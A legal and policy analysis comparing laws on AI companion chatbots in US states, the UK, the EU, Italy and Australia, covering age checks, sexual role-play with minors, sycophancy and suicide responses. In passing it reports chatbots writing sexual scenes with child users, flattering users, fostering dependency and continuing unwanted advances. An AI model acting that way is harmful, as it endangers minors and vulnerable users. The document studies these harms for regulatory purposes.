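*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by 1 September 2026. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. S9051B and SB 1119 came later, but both are from states already on the list.

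| Subject | States with a rule | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | All twelve | Some require one notice, others repeated notices; Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human to any user |
| Responding to suicidal users | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Extra protection for minors | Ten; New York and Rhode Island had none | Most apply when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor |
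| Sexual content | Generally part of the protection for minors | Most require reasonable measures to block it |

Colorado and Georgia also require providers to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. This limit sensibly avoids demanding identification from every user of a harmless chatbot, but it relies on the provider's own assessment of the risk.

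Connecticut's law comes closest to the bill that Newsom vetoed. Tobey and colleagues write that it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The law's effect depends on whether a court considers the language model alone or the whole product with its filters. Almost any good language model can write a sexual scene, so a test of the model alone would effectively ban companion chatbots for minors. A test of the whole product would allow a well-filtered chatbot, but someone would have to decide how often a filter can fail before its failure is foreseeable.

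Neither Texas nor New Hampshire is among the twelve, although both have laws on sexual or dangerous conversations with chatbots.

### What New York forbids

S9051B takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that providers may not offer to minors. In plainer words, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
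- claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority over them
- present its replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- ask uninvited questions about the user's emotions, or raise them unprompted
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
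- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
- have other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general bans them by regulation
- promote or help with suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
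- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The last item is plainly meant to cover written scenes, since it includes chatbots that "describe" sexual conduct. But the law's definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from a part of the federal criminal code that deals with pictures. That part requires some acts to be "graphic", which federal law defines by what a viewer can see. A provider could argue that text doesn't let a viewer see any of these acts. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the word "describe" with almost no effect.

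The first item may have a larger effect. Read literally, it would end most role-play for minors, including scenes that nobody objects to, because a detective in a murder mystery is a fictional human and a wizard is a living being. It would also cover a shopkeeper in a fantasy game if a generative model writes the shopkeeper's lines, because New York didn't copy California's exemption for video games.

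Users also get the restricted version unless the provider has used a permitted method to determine that they aren't minors. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, the provider must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires keeping it.

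A provider that honestly mistakes a minor for an adult does not seem to be liable. The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the provider actually knows to be under 18, so a 17-year-old who passes a proper age check isn't one. The definition is harder to apply when the chatbot has inferred the user's age, as ChatGPT did in some of Common Sense Media's tests. A court might have to decide whether the chatbot's output counts as the provider's actual knowledge.

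Only the attorney general can bring a case under S9051B. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law voids contract terms that shift a company's liability to its users, which would stop a provider from relying on terms like xAI's. A court can also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability.

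Supporters described the law as the strongest of its kind. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, called offering dangerous features to children "reckless endangerment" (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, was more cautious. She told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, and asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

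For example, a model that tells a child their story is wonderful may be sycophantic, or the story may be good. Researchers test for sycophancy by comparing many replies or checking whether a model changes a correct answer under pressure. S9051B doesn't define sycophancy, and its list covers anything the chatbot does "at any point" in a conversation, so one gushing compliment might count. The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, but companies have only about two months between the law's signing and its start date.

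### What California requires

SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first of these laws with protections designed for minors. A provider that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

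That wording leaves out most of what investigators found on Character.AI. When the chatbot's character kisses and undresses a character played by a child, the scene is written, so there is no picture, and the chatbot may never say that the child should do anything sexual because it is only narrating. The wording would clearly cover a chatbot that asked a child to undress in real life.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The fixed minimum matters because emotional harm is hard to measure in dollars. If a company's ten violations injured a child, the family could claim $10,000 without proving a larger loss. But the right to sue only covers violations of SB 243, so it doesn't help much with written scenes that the law doesn't prohibit.

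SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, replaces these protections for minors. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires providers either to find out a user's age, mainly from an age signal sent by the device or app store, or to treat every user as a child.

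Providers that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include having exchanges with a child that involve obscene matter or sexual abuse material, expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child, claiming to have emotions, praising the child excessively, and encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot. The restriction on romantic interest is particularly useful because it would cover the early part of many conversations that testers recorded, before anything explicit happened.

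California defines obscene matter in much the same way as the *Miller* test, so the rule on sexual material might not cover a sexual scene with some literary value, even with a 13-year-old user. The ban on romance might still apply, but if the child was playing an invented adult, the provider could argue that its character was attracted to that adult and not to the child. The California State Senate's press release, *A Victory for Children*, lists "romantic roleplaying" among the harms, which suggests that the bill was meant to cover this.

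By default, a child's chatbot must have no lasting memory of earlier conversations and send no push notifications. A child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The law allows some conversations to be stored for users aged 16 and 17, with conditions.

If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the provider must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher reports that providers will have to alert parents, but the text allows the crisis line instead at this stage.

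Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can still sue, but the bill has no $1,000 minimum, and a child who claims emotional harm must have suffered serious distress. Providers with at least $500 million in annual revenue also need an independent safety audit, the first by January 2029 for chatbots already available. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most character platforms, including those where investigators found the worst material.

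California may have fewer rules about children and companion chatbots in the first half of 2027 than it had in 2026. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's protections for known minors and sets no later date for this, and Californian laws usually take effect on the following 1 January. The main replacements don't start until 1 July 2027.

### New Hampshire's child-endangerment rule

New Hampshire's *House Bill 143* (2025) extends the criminal law on endangering children to AI-generated conversations. The bill makes it an offence to facilitate, encourage, offer, solicit or recommend certain acts, including sexual conduct and self-harm, to a child through such a conversation. It also gives people a right to sue.

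This approach is more direct than regulating a chatbot's memory or compliments, and it does not restrict harmless role-play. But according to Orrick, a provider must "knowingly" direct the communication to a child. A company whose software answers millions of messages an hour will say that no one at the company knew about any particular one. Prosecutors could more easily convict a small operator who knew children used the site and had written instructions for the chatbot to proposition them. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that writes a sexual scene with a child user is encouraging sexual conduct or only describing it.

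### What adults are owed

Most of the protections for adults concern suicide and disclosure that the chatbot isn't human. Under New York's first law, a companion must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). It needs to give the opening notice only once a day. The provider must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. California has a similar rule on suicide but requires the notice only if a reasonable person would think that the chatbot was human.

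None of these rules stops an adult from acting out rape or incest with a chatbot playing another adult. They also do not help an adult whose companion keeps making sexual advances after being told to stop, although New York entitles that user to a reminder every three hours that the companion is a machine.

S9051B affects adults indirectly. An adult in New York who refuses an age check must get the version without sexual content, which excludes both abusive scenes and ordinary erotica. Adults who pass the check can access both.

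Texas bans developing or distributing an AI system that can hold sexual text conversations while imitating a child, according to the law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*. The ban applies whatever the user's age. It covers simulated abuse between an adult and a chatbot playing a fictional minor, but not role-played rape or incest between adult characters.

The statute requires that the developer or distributor acted intentionally, which should protect a company whose general-purpose model occasionally produces prohibited content. A platform that knowingly keeps a category of child characters would have a much weaker defence. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, so a parent who finds such a site can report it but can't sue under it.

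The Texas rule may not survive a First Amendment challenge, because it also covers conversations that aren't obscene. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court protected images of invented minors that were neither obscene nor made with real children, and written fiction has at least as strong a claim to protection. Texas could answer that it regulates a product that responds to the user, unlike a book or film. The difficulty with that argument is that the law identifies the product by the text it produces.

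China's internet regulator published draft Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services in December 2025. The draft gave adults less freedom, because it prohibited obscene content for users of any age, but more protection in one respect. It required emotional companions to let users leave easily and to stop promptly when a user asked to quit, whether with a button or a keyword. This requirement would have directly addressed the complaint that Replika didn't stop.

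Several other duties in the Chinese draft resemble American ones, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion. If a user threatened suicide, a person had to take over the conversation. This is more demanding than sending the user a crisis number, and more intrusive, since the company has to monitor private conversations and have staff ready to read them.

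### Congress and the White House

Congress could replace this patchwork with one national law. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require providers to verify users' ages, ban AI companions for minors, and make it a crime to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct. A year later, ABC News described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI".

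A national ban on companion chatbots for minors would be simpler than New York's twelve features, but it would also need to define a companion. A definition like New York's first would let providers avoid the ban by removing the chatbot's memory. A definition like S9051B's would stop teenagers from using almost any chatbot.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would override many of them but leave child safety protections in place. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the companion chatbot laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

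The exception for child safety would probably cover most of SB 1119 and S9051B. It would be less likely to cover rules that protect adults, including a future requirement that companion chatbots stop when an adult tells them to.

### Rules on content and rules on design

Content rules limit what a chatbot may write, such as sexual scenes with minors, while design rules limit how the product works, such as whether it remembers users or sends them notifications. One practical advantage of design rules is that a regulator can check whether notifications are off without reading anyone's conversations. Another is that they don't depend on a filter that may mistake a survivor's account of abuse for a fantasy.

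Design rules may also be easier to defend in court, because American judges are more suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content, so legislators have a reason to present their rules as design rules. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* calls S9051B "design-based", and the law refers to "design features". But nine of its twelve features are defined by the content of the chatbot's outputs. A ban on flattery, for example, regulates words. The 12-hour limit on using personal information is a much better example of a design rule.

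The label matters most for adults who refuse an age check. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court accepted such checks for sexual material that states may keep from children. S9051B also makes adults prove their age before a chatbot can give a personal opinion or play a human character, neither of which is obscene, even for children. New York could argue that it is protecting users from a deceptive product, but that argument is weak when a user has chosen a character from a menu and knows it is fictional.

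California's time limits and memory rules are easier to defend, but they would do little to prevent role-play of illegal scenarios. ParentsTogether Action's testers spent only 15 minutes with most characters, well within the one-hour limit. Turning off memory doesn't help either if the character card already describes an abuser and a victim. These rules are better suited to preventing dependence, because a teenager is less likely to centre their life on a companion whose memory of them is erased every night.

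Content rules apply to the role-play itself, but they need to be specific. A company can train a model to refuse "sexual role-play with a user under 18", and ChatGPT refused every such request in Common Sense Media's tests. Training a model to avoid "emotional appeals" is much less reliable, because anything a sad character says in a story could count as one.

Both kinds of rule give providers an incentive to exclude minors completely. Under SB 1119, a provider that bars children avoids the risk assessment, the default settings, the safety policy and the fourteen restrictions on the chatbot's behavior, though it must still check ages and publish a description of its method. For a companion app that earns little from teenagers, this is probably the cheapest choice. Exclusion would protect those teenagers unless they moved to an operator that ignores American law. The New York attorney general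 can sue such an operator "within or outside the state" but may not be able to find it.

Neither New York nor California requires companion chatbots to have a stop button outside the conversation, although this design feature would help adults most. A regulator could test compliance by pressing the button, and the rule wouldn't require the state to decide which fantasies are acceptable or the provider to check anyone's age.

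## Bringing chatbots under existing online-safety and data law

Britain, the European Union and Australia have mostly relied on broader laws on online safety, personal data and AI. These laws give regulators some power over sexual chatbots, but whether a law covers a service often depends on details that have little to do with how dangerous the service is.

### What the Online Safety Act covers

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services, and to protect children from some lawful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act mainly covers search services and user-to-user services, where people can come across what other users post. It also requires providers that publish their own pornography to check users' ages.

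An analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), lists three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the UK's Online Safety Act: users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it doesn't generate pornography. A chatbot that writes very explicit scenes can still meet the last condition, because the age-check duty doesn't apply to text-only pornography.

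| Service | Does the Act cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Character platform | Yes | Users publish characters for other people to use |
| Private companion app that only writes text | Probably not | It has no sharing and no search, and its pornography is text |
| The same app with explicit generated pictures | Yes, for age checks | The pictures count as pornography |
| Assistant that searches the web | Yes, at least for search | It works as a search service |
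| Model on the user's own computer | No | Nobody is providing an internet service |

Closing the gap would change little for Chub AI, where Graphika found most of the sexualised child characters. Its users share characters, so the Act already applies if the site has enough of a connection to Britain. The gap matters more for companion apps that keep each user's character private.

Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created, but could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service in the same way, according to the British culture department's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (DCMS, 2026). McGlynn and colleagues point out that the Online Safety Act didn't prevent the scandal even where it applied.

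A service covered by the Act doesn't have to block every abusive scene either. The strictest duties concern priority offences, which are crimes that providers must take active steps to keep off their services. These include CSAM offences. Obscenity is one of the few English offences that might apply to a written scene of rape or incest, but it is a priority offence only if the obscene work encourages certain sexual offences against children. That could cover some character cards, though a court would have to decide whether a fictional scene encourages the real crime.

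Content that isn't on the priority list counts as illegal under the Act only if the offence has an individual victim. A scene between two invented adults has no such victim, so the Act's duties probably don't apply to it, even if a prosecutor could call it obscene.

### From "dangerous deployment" to the Crime and Policing Act

In March 2026 McGlynn and colleagues proposed a new crime, the "dangerous deployment" of an AI chatbot. A company or person would commit it by releasing a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. A chatbot would count as dangerous if, for example, its replies risked causing or contributing to serious physical or psychological harm to users.

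They compare the proposal to existing crimes of endangerment, such as dangerous driving, selling unsafe food and being in charge of a dangerous dog. A dangerous driver is guilty even if the car hits nobody. Prosecutors would likewise not have to prove that a chatbot had injured someone, which was one of the hardest questions in the American lawsuits. Whether directors knew about a particular character should also matter less, because the court would look at what the company had done to make its product safe.

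The proposed offence is based on danger to users, so it suits chatbot-initiated abuse better than simulated abuse. Critics of simulated abuse mostly fear harm to people other than the user, a concern the offence would not address.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, took a similar idea to Parliament. On 18 March the Lords approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), another law firm's article, explains that for adult users the offence covered only content that promotes terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For under-18s, it also covered material that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, including pornography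 and the encouragement of suicide. Companies would have had to assess the risks before release, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

The Lords' offence would not have covered a rape scene written for an adult unless a court thought the scene promoted violence. It may also have left a gap in the protection for children. The Online Safety Act excludes text-only material from the pornography that services must keep from children. If the new offence had used the same definition, a chatbot could have written a sexual scene with a 13-year-old without producing "pornographic" content.

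On 14 April, the House of Commons rejected the plan to criminalise developers of harmful chatbots, according to *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026). The bill became law on 29 April.

Law firms disagree about what the Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both state that the Act creates an offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content. Osborne Clarke concludes that the Act only lays the groundwork for regulating chatbots. In June, six weeks after the bill became law, RPC still described the Lords' amendments as pending.

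Osborne Clarke is right that section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act but creates no offence. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists all 78 of the Act's measures, and this power is the only one about chatbots in general. Wiggin and Clyde & Co were probably describing the version the Lords had approved.

The Act does create several offences that could affect sexual chatbots:

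- making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse
- making or supplying a "nudification" tool, which produces fake intimate images of a person
- running or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse
- possessing or publishing pornography that shows incest, or in which adults pretend to be under 16

The pornography offences concern images. The new law makes it a crime to keep a film of actors pretending to be under 16, but that offence does not cover acting out the same scene in writing with a chatbot. Parliament has therefore widened the difference between how English law treats pictures and written scenes.

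Another change, in force since 29 June 2026, makes a company guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, which could include the head of a platform's character catalogue. This makes companies easier to prosecute, because prosecutors no longer have to prove that the offender was senior enough to be the company's "directing mind and will". But the manager must still have personally committed the offence, with any knowledge or intention it requires, so a company whose managers never look at the catalogue remains fairly safe from prosecution under this rule.

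### A crime or a regulator

One argument for a criminal offence is that the risk of prison would give directors a personal incentive to comply, whereas a company can budget for a fine and its shareholders bear the cost. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports the view of Owen Bennett, formerly of Ofcom, that big technology companies see online safety as a cost of doing business. An offence based on reasonable steps would also apply to new products before ministers add them to a list.

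The main difficulty is deciding what steps are reasonable. Even the most reliable companion in the CompanionSafe tests failed in about 5 percent of the longest conversations, when a simulated user pushed for a harmful reply. A jury would have to decide which failure rate is criminal, and developers couldn't know the answer in advance. Some would respond by making their models refuse anything that resembles abuse, including legitimate requests from survivors and novelists.

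The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. When they proposed the new power on 2 March, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act applied unevenly to chatbots, and that leaving the details to regulations would let the government consult on emerging risks and then act quickly.

Under section 248, ministers can make AI providers assess risks, reduce illegal content and report child sexual abuse. They can also give Ofcom powers to investigate and fine, and can exempt some kinds of service. This power is called a Henry VIII clause because it lets ministers rewrite an Act of Parliament through regulations. Parliament can accept or reject the regulations but can't amend them. Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the change amounted to adding about a third to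 the Act.

Woods also objected that the power had to be limited to illegal activity to fit into a crime bill, even though chatbots cause other problems, such as addiction. She called the result "a partial solution". McGlynn and colleagues similarly point out that role-played rape and incest may not be illegal. They would have preferred Parliament to write the duties into the Act itself, including risk assessments before and after release and specific rules for companion chatbots.

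The wording of section 248 supports this criticism. Ministers can go beyond the priority offences, but "illegal content" keeps its existing meaning under the Act, so they couldn't use the power simply to forbid an adult's lawful role-play, however violent. Parliament would have to pass another law to remove this limit, which defenders of private fantasy will see as sensible.

Regulation is a better response than criminal law to failures nobody intended, because Ofcom can order a company to fix its safeguards without proving a crime. It is weaker against an operator who wants the abusive scenes and ignores the regulator. A criminal offence would deter that operator more, but only if the police could find and arrest them.

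### What ministers have proposed since

So far the government has been slower than its letter implied. The power came into force on 29 April, but ministers didn't start consulting on how to use it until 8 December. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and DCMS says the government will lay regulations before Parliament later that year. Section 249 of the Act also requires a progress report by the end of 2026, unless ministers have published draft regulations by then.

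The consultation proposes a new category of AI services that Ofcom would supervise, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). It assumes the gap should be closed and seeks views on how to do so. The proposals would also cover image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. This breadth partly addresses McGlynn and colleagues' concern that rules written only for chatbots would soon be out of date.

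In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that it would bar under-18s from chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content. It would also stop other chatbots from offering children features that allow sexually explicit content or sexual role-play, according to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The announcement isn't limited to illegal content or pictures, so regulations that followed it closely would cover the text-only scenes that the Online Safety Act leaves out.

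These rules aren't in force yet. In its July response to the same consultation, DSIT promised a first set of regulations by the end of 2026, but those concern social media for under-16s. It promised further regulations within a year. The government also plans to require chatbots to impose breaks on users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

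There will probably be arguments over which services "primarily" offer sexualised content. A service whose front page is full of sexual characters can't easily deny that it does, but the answer isn't obvious for a large platform such as Character.AI, where many popular characters are romantic without being explicit. The distinction matters less because the rule for other chatbots would also prevent children from having sexual role-play.

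Ofcom is still gathering evidence on companion chatbots. Its discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), published on 24 November, covers how people in Britain use them and what this could mean for online safety.

### The Replika fine

Italy used data protection law against a companion chatbot three years before Britain took its new power. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, and to explain clearly how it uses the data. A companion app can't operate without personal data, because every message users write about themselves is likely to contain some.

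When the Italian authority blocked Replika in February 2023, it found that the app did not meet the GDPR's transparency rules. Replika's developer, Luka, also couldn't rely on a contract with under-age users, because children can't make a valid contract of this kind under Italian law. The app had no real age check and didn't shut out users who said they were minors.

In May 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. According to BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, the fine was for failing to identify a legal basis for using people's data, having an inadequate privacy policy and not sufficiently verifying users' ages. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model.

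Data law is useful to a regulator because it applies to text as well as pictures, and to private chats as well as shared characters. Italy's data protection authority didn't have to prove that Replika had harmed anyone or decide which fantasies are acceptable. It could also act within days in 2023, although the fine took more than two years.

The same features limit what data law can achieve. A provider that checks ages, writes a clear privacy policy and obtains valid consent could offer adults simulated rape without breaking these rules. Valid consent is hard to obtain, however, because the GDPR gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, and BEUC doubts that consent is an adequate basis when a vulnerable user is confiding in a companion.

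### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes only light duties on most companion chatbots. The duty that most clearly applies is disclosure, which requires providers to design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Disclosure may help a lonely user who has begun to believe that a companion is human. But it doesn't restrict the content of a scene, and people who look for an abusive character on Chub AI already know that it is a machine.

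The EU has also banned "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban could affect a companion app that lets users turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image. It doesn't stop a chatbot from writing about the colleague, or from acting out a scene with an invented character.

Article 5 of the AI Act looks more promising. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour by using manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age or another vulnerability, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion that makes a lonely teenager feel guilty for leaving might qualify. BEUC thinks the significant-harm requirement often excludes psychological damage, and wants the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation explicitly. The Act's introductory text does mention psychological health, so the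 greater obstacle may be proving that the harm was significant and that the technique was likely to cause it.

BEUC's partner, a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, tested three services in the EU by posing as vulnerable users. The results, published in 2026, varied considerably:

| Service | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Replika | Strong guardrails, but a design that encourages dependency |
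| Character.AI | Deception and sexualised content, without protections |
| Snapchat's My AI | Fewer features for young users, but some remaining concerns |

The result for Replika contrasts sharply with the complaints in its older reviews. Pressure from the Italian authority may have contributed, but Luka has also changed its models and policies several times since 2023, so the test can't establish the cause. When a tester asked Replika to be his girlfriend, it replied that it had thought of asking the same thing. The reply breaks no obvious rule, which illustrates why BEUC is concerned about dependency as well as explicit content.

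BEUC wants effective age checks, limits on sexualised and manipulative conversations with minors, and liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case. It also wants the planned Digital Fairness Act, a new consumer law, to ban addictive design and chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Most of these proposals would protect users from companion chatbots. Apart from the rules for minors, they would not restrict simulated abuse between an adult and a chatbot.

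### Australia's codes

Australia already has binding rules on sexual conversations between chatbots and children. In September 2025, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes that cover companion chatbots. The codes took effect in March 2026. Providers must use age assurance to keep children away from sexually explicit material, and must protect them from content about suicide and self-harm. A company that breaks the codes can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

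In October 2025 the commissioner sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they were protecting children. The notices didn't accuse the companies of an offence, but a company that ignores one can face daily fines.

Some services have since withdrawn from Australia or blocked visitors from the country. This protects many children from stumbling on them, but it also removes the service for Australian adults, including those who used it lawfully, and leaves the characters available everywhere else. Australia has only about 27 million people, so a small operator may find it cheaper to give up that market than to install an age check, though it would find it much harder to give up the United States.

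Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* groups Australia with Britain, California and New York as places that regulate particular categories of generated content. This approach has the same weakness for adults in Australia as elsewhere, because the codes don't restrict adults' access to the content a companion produces when it persists with unwanted advances.

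Australia also lets people complain directly to the commissioner, who can order the removal of serious online abuse. Ofcom doesn't investigate individual complaints about online safety. McGlynn and colleagues want Britain to create an Online Safety Commission that would investigate them and could also order compensation. This would particularly help someone like the professor in the Massachusetts case, who needed a platform to remove a chatbot faster than a lawsuit would allow.

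### Reaching small and foreign providers

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum is £18 million for any company with revenue below £180 million, so a site that earned £2 million a year could in theory be fined nine times its revenue. Ofcom must keep fines proportionate, and would normally impose a much smaller one.

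A fine deters an operator less when the operator doubts that the regulator can collect it. If a foreign operator faces a fine of £1 million but thinks Ofcom has only a 5 percent chance of collecting it, the expected cost is £50,000, which may be less than the operator earns from its British users. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

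American courts generally don't enforce other countries' penalties, and they would be especially reluctant to do so over lawful American speech. Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that American politicians also accuse Britain and the EU of trying to apply their online safety laws outside their own territory. The new British power allows regulations to cover foreign AI services with links to the UK, but it can't make a foreign court cooperate.

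Ofcom has trouble showing results even in the UK. According to Smith, supporters of the Online Safety Act complain that its enforcement is a "paper tiger". Ofcom replies that it has to consult, gather evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies before it acts. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records a November hearing at which the chair said that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect. Bringing more chatbots under the Act will add to Ofcom's work.

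If a service ignores a fine, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block it. A block works well against casual visitors and children who don't know how to get round it, but users can still connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. MLex reports that British ministers have decided not to ban VPNs or restrict them by age because they found little evidence that children widely use them to evade protections. That evidence has little bearing on adults who are determined to reach a particular site, the group that the rehearsal argument is about.

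Courts can also order app stores to stop offering a service. Such an order would seriously threaten Replika or Character.AI, which depend on their apps, but would affect Chub AI much less because people can use it in a web browser.

Payment companies have more influence over sites that charge. The site where the Internet Watch Foundation found criminal images charged for unlimited access, so losing card payments would have damaged its business. Some operators could switch to cryptocurrency, but many customers wouldn't. A British court can order payment firms to stop serving a site, and the firms may also act on their own to protect their reputations.

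Voluntary action by payment firms can harm lawful work. In July 2025 the online game shop itch.io hid its adult games from search after payment companies questioned its content. The companies acted after a campaign against a game about rape and incest, but the shop's response affected thousands of other titles, including some with no abusive content. Their creators could not appeal to a regulator or judge. A court order against a named site takes longer but does much less harm to others.

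All these measures work best on companies with a public brand, paying customers and an app to lose, and those companies tend to have better safeguards already. An anonymous operator with a free website can often move to a new address faster than a regulator can obtain an order. Authorities where the operator lives have much stronger powers. American prosecutors could have Thomas Alan Arthur imprisoned for the stories on his website, and Chinese police could arrest Alien Chat's developers, because the defendants lived in their countries. When the operator lives abroad, British or Australian authorities need help from a country that also treats the material as illegal, and many countries don't outlaw written fiction of this kind.
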